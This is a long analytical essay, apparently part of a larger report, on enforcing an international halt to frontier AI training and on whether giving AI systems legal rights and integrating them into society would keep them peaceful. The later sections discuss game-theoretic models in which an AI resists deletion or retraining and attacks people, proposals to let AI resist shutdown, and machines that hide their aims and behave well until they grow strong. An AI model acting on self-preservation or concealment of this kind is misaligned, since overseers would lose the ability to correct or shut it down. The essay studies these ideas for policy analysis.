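Suppose, for illustration, that each year the computing power available for a training run doubles and better algorithms double what developers get from a given amount of it. Training would then become four times as powerful each year. Without a halt, developers would take four such steps in four years, with time to test each new model. If a halt stopped only training for four years, while hardware and algorithms kept improving, developers could afterward make the whole 256-fold jump in one run, and people would have no experience with the models in between.

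A halt on chips removes part of this jump. If the supply of computing power stayed fixed, only the 16-fold gain from algorithms would remain. If algorithm research also slowed to half speed because researchers couldn't try their ideas at full scale, the jump would be fourfold, the same as in one ordinary year.

Will Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday are among more than two dozen researchers who proposed such a halt in October 2026. They told Nautilus that for about ten years, chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training. ChatGPT would keep working. There would still be an overhang, because factories would learn to make better chips and some of that knowledge would help them build training chips later. But they would need time to switch production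 back, so developers could not restart at full scale as soon as the halt ended.

The objection is also limited because even the 256-fold jump would only bring developers to where they would have been without a halt, and the world would have faced less capable AI until then. The jump could still make a halt harmful if people depend on steady exposure to slightly better models to stay safe, so a halt that covers training but not chips should probably be short or end in stages.

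### Would less careful developers take the lead?

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He still wants the leading developers to slow down. The larger their lead, the more they can slow down if others don't.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the most capable American models by an average of seven months since 2023. A few months earlier, it had put the gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download, at about three months. Newer models may have changed both gaps. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, American developers with a seven-month lead would still be a month ahead after a six-month halt, but five months behind after a year-long one.

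This probably overstates how quickly China would take the lead, because a follower can copy methods that already work, while a leader has to find new ones. Fithian also told Nautilus that the whole of China has less hardware than OpenAI alone, and that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Chinese developers might therefore catch up with paused American developers fairly soon, but find it much harder to overtake them.

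The risk that China would overtake the United States is a strong objection to an American halt of several years, but a weak one to a halt of a few months. It doesn't apply if China halts too, which is the case Fithian and Holliday's group studied. They assume that each country would stop only if it could check that the other had stopped.

A company that pauses alone has even less time, because the leading developers are close together. Bostrom still finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up.

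### Who would control a halt, and who would end it?

A government that can forbid frontier training gains power over an important technology. Bostrom fears that the system for enforcing a halt could push the world towards totalitarianism. He also warns that an exemption for national security would move AI work into military programmes, with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses. This shift could make it easier for a small group to seize power.

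But even without a halt, power is concentrated in the few companies that can afford to train frontier models. A short halt could be fairly unobtrusive, because inspectors would need to watch only the owners of very large data centres. A long halt would be more intrusive, because as algorithms improved, dangerous training would take fewer chips and inspectors would have to watch many more people. In Bostrom's extreme case, people could eventually run dangerous models on consumer hardware.

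Exempting military AI training from a halt would undo most of the benefit and could easily make the halt worse than none, because the most capable systems would continue to improve where the fewest outsiders could examine them.

Bostrom also worries that a temporary halt could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. He compares this to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. Each year, officials could think it safer to wait another year, even if they would have rejected a 50-year halt at the start. Healthy officials would also have less reason to hurry than the people dying in the meantime.

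An expiry date would help, because supporters would have to win the argument again to extend the halt. Each time, legislators could ask them how far the risk had fallen over the past year and how far they expected it to fall in the next. If the yearly fall was well under half a percentage point, people alive today would probably be better off ending the halt, unless the risk was already very high or AI had much less to offer than Bostrom assumes.

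## Could a halt be enforced?

Even a well-designed halt would fail if a country or company could secretly ignore it. States have restricted dangerous technologies before, and those cases give some idea of when such limits work.

### Earlier bans and moratoriums

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new toxin genes might escape from a laboratory. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that still prohibited the most dangerous experiments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,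 2025) cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily give up some research when they are unsure they can contain the danger.

That moratorium lasted only seven months, though, and most of the laboratories depended on public grants. Leading AI developers are companies with billions of dollars at stake. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* makes the same comparison and observes that commercial rivals rarely show the restraint that scientific rivals may show.

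The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of the work in a nominally civilian network called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. AI presents a similar problem, because a data centre that runs chatbots can look much like one that trains new models. But frontier training is probably harder to hide than a flask of bacteria, because it currently takes a building full of chips.

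The Montreal Protocol of 1987 worked much better. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, and every country has joined it. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, substitutes were in development, and members restricted trade with non-members. Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported more of one CFC in the air than declared production could explain, and others later traced much of the excess to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, which would make a halt easier to enforce. But air sampling can't detect a secret training run, and AI companies have no substitute for frontier models that would earn them as much.

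The environmental writer Bill McKibben cites two older cases. Japan made many guns in the 16th century, but its rulers later allowed only a few licensed gunsmiths to make them, and guns played little part in Japanese warfare until the 19th century. Ming China sent huge fleets as far as East Africa between 1405 and 1433, then stopped the voyages and for long periods banned private sea trade. Sotala and Yampolskiy do not accept these as precedents for giving up AGI. In each case, a single government that saw little threat from abroad chose the restriction, and neither restriction lasted. Chinese smugglers evaded the trade ban until the court relaxed it in 1567, and Japan rearmed after American warships forced it to open its ports in 1854.

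Their broader claim, that the world has never permanently given up a general-purpose technology, still looks correct. CFCs had many uses, but they were a single family of chemicals, much narrower than electricity or computing. However, states have often kept a technology while giving up its most dangerous form. They use lasers but have banned laser weapons designed to blind people, and a 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Stopping the largest training runs for ten years would resemble these limits more than giving up computers. The claim is therefore a strong argument against a permanent ban on AI but a much weaker one against a temporary halt at the frontier.

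Critics of a halt often point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that five countries had nuclear weapons when the treaty began and four more have acquired them since. It credits American power, more than the treaty, with keeping the number low. Scher and colleagues answer that there would probably be more nuclear states without the treaty. But they also consider one uncontrolled superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by their own standard a halt would have to work better than the treaty has.

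### Finding the chips

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. The scope of an AI halt likewise depends on verification, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a system that would let governments and developers slow AI together, but warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026).

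The chips are harder to conceal than the training. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it depends on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, which comes mainly from three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, according to *Building the Pause Button* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* adds that investigators can trace a $400 million purchase, roughly the price of one lithography machine, much more easily than a $40,000 one.

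These bottlenecks are weaker in China. By 2024 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could produce AI chips with older machines, although many came out defective. Will Fithian told Nautilus that China still needs parts from abroad, but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one.

Governments would also have to find the chips that companies have already bought. Fithian argues that these purchases leave long paper trails, because a business that hides an expensive computer from the tax authorities can't deduct its cost. Large clusters can also be detected by the electricity they use and the heat they release. The table is based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which Scher and colleagues use as their reference. Its figures are calculated with each chip performing about 10^15 useful operations a second, which is optimistic, and drawing 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

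| Chips in the cluster | Power | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations | Chance of finding it, by Scher and colleagues' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 hours | 12 days | Very good |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 28 hours | 4 months | Good |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 4 months | 32 years | Poor |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 2 years | 200 years | Poor |

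The LessWrong post *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that chip production should stop because data centres are easy to hide, unlike chip factories. The table supports the claim about data centres only for small ones, which would need years to train a model like today's best.

Once inspectors have found a cluster, they have to determine whether it is training a model or only running one. Training requires the chips to exchange far more data, so chips connected by slow cables could run models but not train large ones. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the owner's declared jobs and check that the results match. Chips that report their own use could eventually replace much of this inspection work, but Scher and colleagues expect a tamper-resistant version to take another two to five years.

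Governments could start enforcing a halt without new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, where they could walk around freely and read work logs and internal messages. These inspections would make it very hard for a known company to cheat, but they would not reveal undeclared laboratories, and they would expose each country's trade secrets to the other.

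### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They were not the first to write such a text. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. But MIRI's draft is much more detailed. It would divide training runs by the number of operations they use:

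- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations would need approval.
- Training with fewer than 10^22 operations would remain free.
- Nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. It would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a model must be to be dangerous, and because better methods will make models of any given size more capable. People could keep using the models they already have.

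A developer who needed approval would hand over the training code and let inspectors see the data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the training run in writing at the site, so either country could stop it. The developer could use only methods on an approved list.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a registered facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Owners would still own their chips, but small owners might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a registered site, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

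The draft allows exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, sometimes above the 10^24 limit. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, initially with only the United States and China as members. A country that suspected a secret project could ask for an inspection. If the council agreed unanimously, the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each superpower could therefore block inspections of its own sites, though a refusal would look suspicious. Each country would also use its own satellites and spies.

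Countries would respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. Scher and colleagues compare these strikes with the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Such a threat might deter a small state, but few governments would bomb a data centre in a country with a large nuclear arsenal. If the United States or China cheated, the other would most likely respond by resuming the race. A country could leave the agreement after 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up its large clusters. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

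The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that it would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets through inspections. They also admit that no government is ready to sign. Because the chips would still exist, a country that openly broke the agreement might build a dangerous system quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories would lengthen this "breakout time" to perhaps a decade or more, but people would also lose the use of existing AI.

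The draft also assumes that the models already in use are fairly safe. MIRI's companion paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), separates limits on training from limits on inference, and points out that training limits matter less once someone has trained a dangerous system. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not find it obvious that running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. METR's finding that AI has sped up development at Anthropic makes the draft's assumption harder to rely on. If current models can help design better ones, inspectors may need to check what people ask the models to do, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

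### Chips that cannot train

Fithian, Wesley Holliday and their colleagues prefer changing the chips to monitoring every use of them. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of them describe the group's proposed ten-year "hardwired pause", in which inference-only chips would replace those that can train frontier models.

A manufacturer can make chips that run AI models but cannot train them, because running a model is simpler than training it. To answer a question, a chip passes data through the model in one direction and leaves the weights unchanged. Training also requires working backwards from each error and changing the weights. The manufacturer can restrict the operations used only in training, or go further and build the weights of one approved model into the circuits. Holliday told Nautilus that such chips would also stop an AI system from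 training its own successor.

Chips built for a single model already exist, but few customers want them because a better model soon comes out. A pause would remove that drawback.

The proposal mainly restricts the type of chip rather than the number of operations. An evader with one ordinary computer could still train a small model, probably unnoticed. To go well beyond today's frontier, an evader would need to run hundreds of thousands of training-capable chips for months or years while pretending to use them for something else. Scientists could keep some training-capable chips in "preserves" under international supervision if they declared their work.

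The plan would be weakest in the first few years, while companies still owned millions of ordinary chips. Governments would have to count these chips, check that nobody trained frontier models on them, and gradually retire them. Until the old chips were gone, the plan would need much of the same inspection as MIRI's plan.

The plan also has drawbacks. The companies that own the approved models would face no new competitors, and the Mint paper warns that they could become monopolists unless governments regulated them. If someone found a dangerous fault in a model built into millions of chips, its developer could not simply retrain it. People could also make an approved model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to reason. And an "inference-only" chip that can load new weights could still be used for some training, because there are methods for adjusting a model without the backward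 step. These methods are slow, which is why the proposal describes the chips as impractical for training rather than incapable of it.

### How a compute limit erodes

Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Anson Ho and others to judge how quickly better training methods weaken a compute limit. The estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if training a model takes 10^26 operations now, training an equally capable one in three years would take about 3.7 × 10^24.

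The table shows how this would help someone with an unregistered cluster of 16 chips. The slower case assumes that a halt halves the current pace of research.

| Years from now | Operations needed at today's pace | Time on 16 chips | Operations needed at half the pace | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 200 years | 10^26 | 200 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 7 years | 1.9 × 10^25 | 38 years |
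| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 10 months | 6.4 × 10^24 | 13 years |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 30 hours | 4.1 × 10^23 | 10 months |

Methods may not keep improving this fast for ten years, but progress can also come suddenly. Ho estimates that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the required compute to about a seventh, equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

If algorithms keep improving at today's pace, a training run within MIRI's 10^24 limit could match a current 10^26 run in a little over four years. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI pause will likely backfire* warns, as Bostrom does, that enforcing a pause could lead to tyranny. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race carries a greater risk of tyranny, since between one and ten people might end up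 controlling a superintelligence. They may be right, but home surveillance would still be unacceptable, as they say themselves. A halt that relies on compute limits therefore has to end within a few years or slow the research that makes those limits less effective.

### Restricting research

MIRI's draft would slow the research by restricting work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to train outside monitored facilities. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to stop progress.

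Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for a government to track. However, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Most would probably obey a law against publishing or funding such work. But a few people with an idea and ordinary computers could continue, and Scher and colleagues concede that intelligence agencies might never notice them.

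A research ban would also face legal problems in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech. The government also used arms-export rules to restrict cryptography until 1996, but strong encryption spread anyway. AI training methods are more like encryption than bombs, because anyone with the right computer can use them once they are public.

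### Missing chips and secret projects

A census of chips would have to be nearly complete. If the world had ten million H100s and inspectors found 99% of them, the missing 100,000 could still perform 10^26 operations in 12 days. The owner would have to either spread them out or power them all in one place, where the electricity use would probably reveal them.

Spreading the chips out requires distributed training, in which computers at many sites work on the same model. A thousand sites with 16 chips each could perform 10^26 operations in about ten weeks if they lost no time waiting for one another. In practice they would lose a lot of time, because internet connections are much slower than the cables inside a data centre. Researchers have been finding ways for sites to communicate less often, which is why MIRI's draft would restrict that work. The chips alone would cost about $500 million,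 and many people would have a chance to notice something at one of the thousand sites.

A government could hide a project better than a company could, since it controls its own tax records and police. MIRI's draft therefore offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, and cancels any contract that forbids whistleblowers to report a violation. The Soviet case suggests that whistleblowers can be the best source of information but may come forward too late. Biopreparat had been running for about 15 years when Pasechnik defected, while a secret AI project might need only one or two years.

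### What the United States and China want

An American halt of more than a few months depends on China stopping too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two countries stopped without involving any others, another country might catch up in a couple of years. The two governments therefore have to agree first and then bring in other countries.

Each would be tempted to cheat, as the teams are in the race model. Let *W* be what a government expects to gain by cheating successfully, *L* what it expects to lose if the other side catches it, and *d* the chance of being caught in time. Cheating pays when

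(1 − *d*) × *W* > *d* × *L*

If *W* and *L* are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If *W* is nine times *L*, the chance has to be at least 90%. Mint points out that the two countries would face this choice repeatedly, so a government that cheated would also lose the benefits of later cooperation, which raises *L*. What leaders believe about superintelligence matters even more. If they expect to control it, *W* is enormous and almost no inspection system is good enough. If they expect to lose control of it, *W* is negative and they have no reason to cheat.

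In 2026 Trump's policy of racing China was mostly based on the first belief, and Nautilus reported that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. In July the AI Futures Project, a group outside government, published a plan for a temporary joint pause. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that he did not oppose growth, but that benefiting from it required avoiding the risks.

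Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not sure that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks. They still want the United States to develop verification technology so that slowing down is an option, and to extend its lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. These aims can conflict. American restrictions on chip sales help preserve the lead, but they also give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which would make a halt much harder to enforce.

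The two governments have taken some small steps. In 2024 they agreed to limit AI's control over nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Axios reported that the countries had agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue, and the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. At the Shenzhen summit that month, Trump defended rapid growth and Xi called for "AI for all", but neither position amounts to an offer to stop. MIRI's draft sets out six stages for reaching a full agreement. Secure communication channels come in the second, and a binding limit on training would take effect only in the fourth.

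## Would integrating AI systems into society keep them peaceful?

Halting research is meant to prevent dangerous machines from being built. Integrating them into society assumes that developers will build them anyway, and it can work only if the machines consider it worthwhile to trade with people, or at least not worthwhile to rob them.

### Law before values

Hanson's 2009 post, which compared life among far more capable machines to retiring abroad, also considered the earlier period when machines are about as capable as people. Someone who moves abroad to work looks for good jobs, cheap goods and little crime, and cares less about how the locals answer surveys about their values. By the same reasoning, Hanson argued, the best machines to live with in that period are productive and law-abiding, and what they want matters little if they get it mainly through trade.

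The comparison with retirement applies once machines are far more capable than people. The young could band together and take the wealth of the old, but they let the old keep it. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a version of this idea in which humanity lives contentedly on a small fraction of the world's wealth and leaves the rest to the machines.

In a follow-up post, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson explained why such robberies are rare. They are hard to organise, and everyone who joins has to fear being the next victim. If short people killed all the tall people tonight, the blond people might be killed next week. It is also harder to rob a group that lives among everyone else, because its members hear of the plan early and have friends and business partners who would be harmed by it. Hanson therefore wanted machines to live and work among people and to use the same courts, banks and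 markets.

The analogy with retirees has a weakness. Young people expect to grow old, so they have a personal reason to protect pensions, but no machine expects to become human. Machines could also agree that only humans may be robbed, and then none of them would need to fear being next. People have drawn similar lines before, as when American courts enforced contracts between settlers while the government took land from Native Americans. Hanson's answer in *Seek Peace, Not Values* is to make the line between people and machines matter less than other divisions, so that many alliances include both.

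J. Storrs Hall also wanted dealings with machines to rest on "universal rules of property and reciprocity". The roboticist Hans Moravec had less faith in markets. He expected more efficient machines to squeeze people out of existence unless governments supported them by taxing the new wealth. He also wanted laws requiring developers to build safe, obedient machines. Moravec's proposals are hard to reconcile with Hanson's warning, in a 1994 essay about human minds copied onto computers, against taxing such minds especially heavily or treating them as property. Hanson argued that resentful outsiders are more likely to revolt.

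Hanson saw law as an alternative to perfecting machines' values. The philosopher David Chalmers had written that, ideally, people could prove that AI systems, and all the systems they went on to build, would always have benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson replied that even attempting this would take very strict controls. He thought it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties.

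### A game with and without rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein model the idea as a game between people and AI systems. They assume that the AI has goals that conflict with people's, can anticipate what people will do, and is moderately powerful, so neither side can be sure of winning a fight. They consider today's systems too weak to qualify.

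Under current law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. The company has good reason to do so, because an AI that shares 80% of the company's goals is worth more to it than one that shares 40%. The AI has reason to resist, since it cannot pursue its goals after deletion. In the game, an attack is any attempt to permanently end the other side's power, so people attack if they try to shut the AI down or retrain it. Each cell gives the AI's payoff first and people's payoff second.

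| Without rights | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects deletion.

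Salib and Goldstein consider giving the AI only a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, while people still take most of its work. In their example, the AI gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get from a fight. People get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get from leaving the AI alone. But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to divide, and no division could give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. The AI would also know that people were tempted to withdraw a right that cost them money.

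Trade creates value that both sides can share. Suppose an AI agrees to design a vaccine for humans in return for computing time. If both keep the bargain, each gets a payoff of 3. Without an enforceable contract, a party that takes the goods and gives nothing back gets 5 and leaves the other with 0, so neither trusts the other enough to deal, and each is left with 1. A court can make the cheat pay damages, which lowers the payoff for cheating to 2, so both sides do best by keeping the bargain.

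An AI would need the rights to make contracts, to own property (otherwise its owner could seize what it earned) and to sue anyone who damaged it. Companies already have all three. A single contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

Each trade is worth little, but trade can go on for a long time, and an attack ends it. After 1,667 trades worth 3 to each side, both sides have earned more than the 5,000 that an attack could bring.

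| With rights | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI trades | 0 and 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

A side that expects trade now does best by trading. But a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Rights make peace possible in this game without guaranteeing it. Let *V* be the value of all future trade to one side, and *p* the chance, as that side sees it, that the other will trade. Trading is the better choice when

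*p* > 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000)

Each side must be more than 50% confident that the other will trade if future trade is worth 6,000, but that threshold falls to 17% if trade is worth 10,000. Two sides that are unsure of each other will therefore rely on trade only if it is worth much more than an attack.

Peace also requires that neither side can foresee the end of trade. Only future trades count, so a side that knew the last one was near would do better to attack first. Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and write that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed for peace. That is true only if the players are very patient. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001, or 3,000, which is less than the payoff from attacking. For peace to hold, the loss can be at most 0.06% per trade. A small chance that each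 trade is the last has the same effect. These payoffs are only illustrations, though, and machines that made thousands of trades a day could easily stay within the limit.

The model also treats all AI systems as one player, so it leaves out the incentive for humans to replace one system with another. A company that trades with a misaligned system may soon be able to build a more obedient one, and would gain by switching off the first and using its computers to run the second. The law would have to stop companies from doing this every time a better system appeared.

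Salib and Goldstein support their case with evidence from human conflicts. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where the two groups have a history of trade. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies linking it with conflict. All of this evidence is about people, who have similar abilities and cannot copy themselves. Even among people, trade has not always prevented war. Britain and Germany traded heavily until they went to war in 1914.

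Some experts fear that rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous machine. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already balances one party's rights against another's, so an AI could have rights and still be shut down after a fair procedure. *Against Coercion* (2026) would protect machines much more strongly, by giving an AI inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computers it needs to exist. An AI that people can easily shut down has more reason to strike first, but people who can hardly shut it down cannot correct a mistake. Allowing shutdown only for proven dangerous conduct would give a law-abiding system little to fear. Because courts are slow, officials would still need some power to act in an emergency.

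### What would human work be worth?

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if people have nothing left to sell. Machines might buy land or minerals from people for a while, but that trade would end once the machines owned what they wanted. Lasting peace therefore depends on people being able to sell their work. People may stay better at some jobs, such as those that need delicate hands. Even if they don't, two parties can gain from trade when one of them is better at everything, by the principle of comparative advantage.

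Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 20 molecules or inspect 10 laboratory samples, while a person can design one molecule or inspect five samples. The AI gives up two designs for each sample it inspects, but the person gives up only a fifth of a design. They agree to trade one inspected sample for one design. The person spends an hour inspecting five samples and receives five designs, four more than they could have made alone. The AI uses the half hour it would have spent on those samples to make ten designs and hands over five, so it gains five.

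The AI gains from trade because its time is scarce. An owner who can cheaply start another copy doesn't have to choose between making designs and inspecting samples. In the example, a copy inspects samples twice as fast as a person, so if it costs $0.50 an hour to run, nobody will pay a person more than $0.25 an hour for the same work. Both sides would still gain from trade at that wage, but the person could not live on it.

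The cost of a copy depends on how scarce computers are. If every available chip is doing work worth $200 an hour, using a machine to inspect samples costs $200 an hour. If the machine inspects ten samples in that time, a person who inspects five could charge up to $100. Salib and Goldstein have this kind of case in mind when they argue that AI work may become so valuable that machines leave lesser tasks to people. But high prices would encourage companies to build more chips. Human wages would stay up only as long as demand for machine work kept ahead of the supply of computers.

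Sotala and Yampolskiy illustrate the danger with an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, pulling ploughs, wagons and carriages. By 1924 there were fewer than two million, because engines had taken over much of their work. Clark pointed out that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

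Unlike horses, people can own things. Hanson mentions the horses in *Seek Peace, Not Values* and answers that modest savings now could support many descendants if property rights stay secure. At a 5% annual return, for example, someone who needs $10,000 a year could live on savings of $200,000. But many people have no such savings, and their living costs could rise. Hanson concedes that the rich may outbid others for scarce goods such as houses with a sea view. Growing food also takes land and energy that machines could use for other things. Moravec's taxes would support people without savings only while a government was able and willing to collect them.

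### Better partners, lawful cheating and hidden aims

Comparative advantage implies that machines would do better to trade with people than to ignore them, but they might do better still by replacing them. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that people clear forests to build homes, even though the forests have some value. Similarly, a machine might take the land and energy that support a person, use them to run another machine, and trade with that machine instead.

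Hanson would reply that such a robbery is expensive and makes every participant afraid of being robbed next. That fear deters machines less than it deters people. Salib and Goldstein point out that copies of one AI with identical goals may act as a single decision-maker. Such copies would have little reason to fear one another. Hanson's argument works better if rival developers build many different systems. *Against Coercion* likewise argues that AI systems would value a shared legal order partly for protection from one another. But people benefit from that order only if the machines cannot agree on one that leaves people out.

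A machine could also ruin people without breaking any law. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that it might sell them addictive products or talk them into a series of bad trades until they had almost nothing left. Every contract would be voluntary, so a court that only checked for consent would enforce them all. Governments already limit some such trades through consumer protection and cooling-off periods, and they could extend those rules. But a regulator would find it hard to recognise manipulation by something much cleverer than its staff. People could hire AI advisers to check each offer, as long as the advisers actually served their interests.

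Sotala and Yampolskiy's third worry is that a machine might hide its aims. Ray Kurzweil hoped that machines closely integrated into society would reflect its values, so he recommended improving those values first. Yampolskiy recounts that the writer David Brin imagined giving machines human-like bodies and raising them as children. But a machine with the wrong goals could behave perfectly throughout such an upbringing. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite evidence that therapy may make some psychopaths more dangerous by improving the social skills they use to manipulate others, though they note that another researcher is more optimistic.

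Hanson would answer that a machine's hidden values don't matter if it obeys the law. That is reasonable as long as the machine would lose more than it gained by breaking the law. But a machine that expects to grow much stronger has a reason to obey until then, so its good record would be weak evidence of what it will do later. Contract and property rights might help it gain that strength. Salib and Goldstein think this danger is less likely than it seems, because the same rights give the machine more to lose from a conflict.

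### Losing influence without an attack

People could lose control of society even if every machine obeyed the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that small advances in AI could erode human influence over the systems that run society until the loss became an existential catastrophe, even without a hostile machine or a sudden breakthrough.

Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and, in wartime, fight. A government that taxed mostly machine-run companies and policed its streets with machines would need its citizens much less. Citizens might keep the right to vote, but they could no longer pressure the government by going on strike. Each step towards this, such as a company replacing its managers with AI or a ministry letting AI draft its rules, could be legal and profitable.

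*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an economic disaster in which companies replace workers with AI until people cannot afford basic necessities. No single system or event causes the disaster, so the protections the paper discusses mainly concern how society integrates AI and provides for people's needs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios assume technical progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. But workers who lose their jobs can vote for taxes or restrictions, and American communities passed dozens of measures against data centres in November 2026. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, though it is less reassuring about the later stages, when votes and strikes might have lost much of their force.

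Hanson's retirees would also have lost most of their influence, and he finds that acceptable as long as they keep their property. But retirees today can vote, and their courts and police consist of people who expect to retire too. Property is secure only while someone with power is willing to defend it, so the comfortable retirement Hanson imagines depends on solving the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They want to limit how fast AI gains influence and strengthen people's influence, which they expect to take regulation, international coordination and new research.

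### Markets of AI agents

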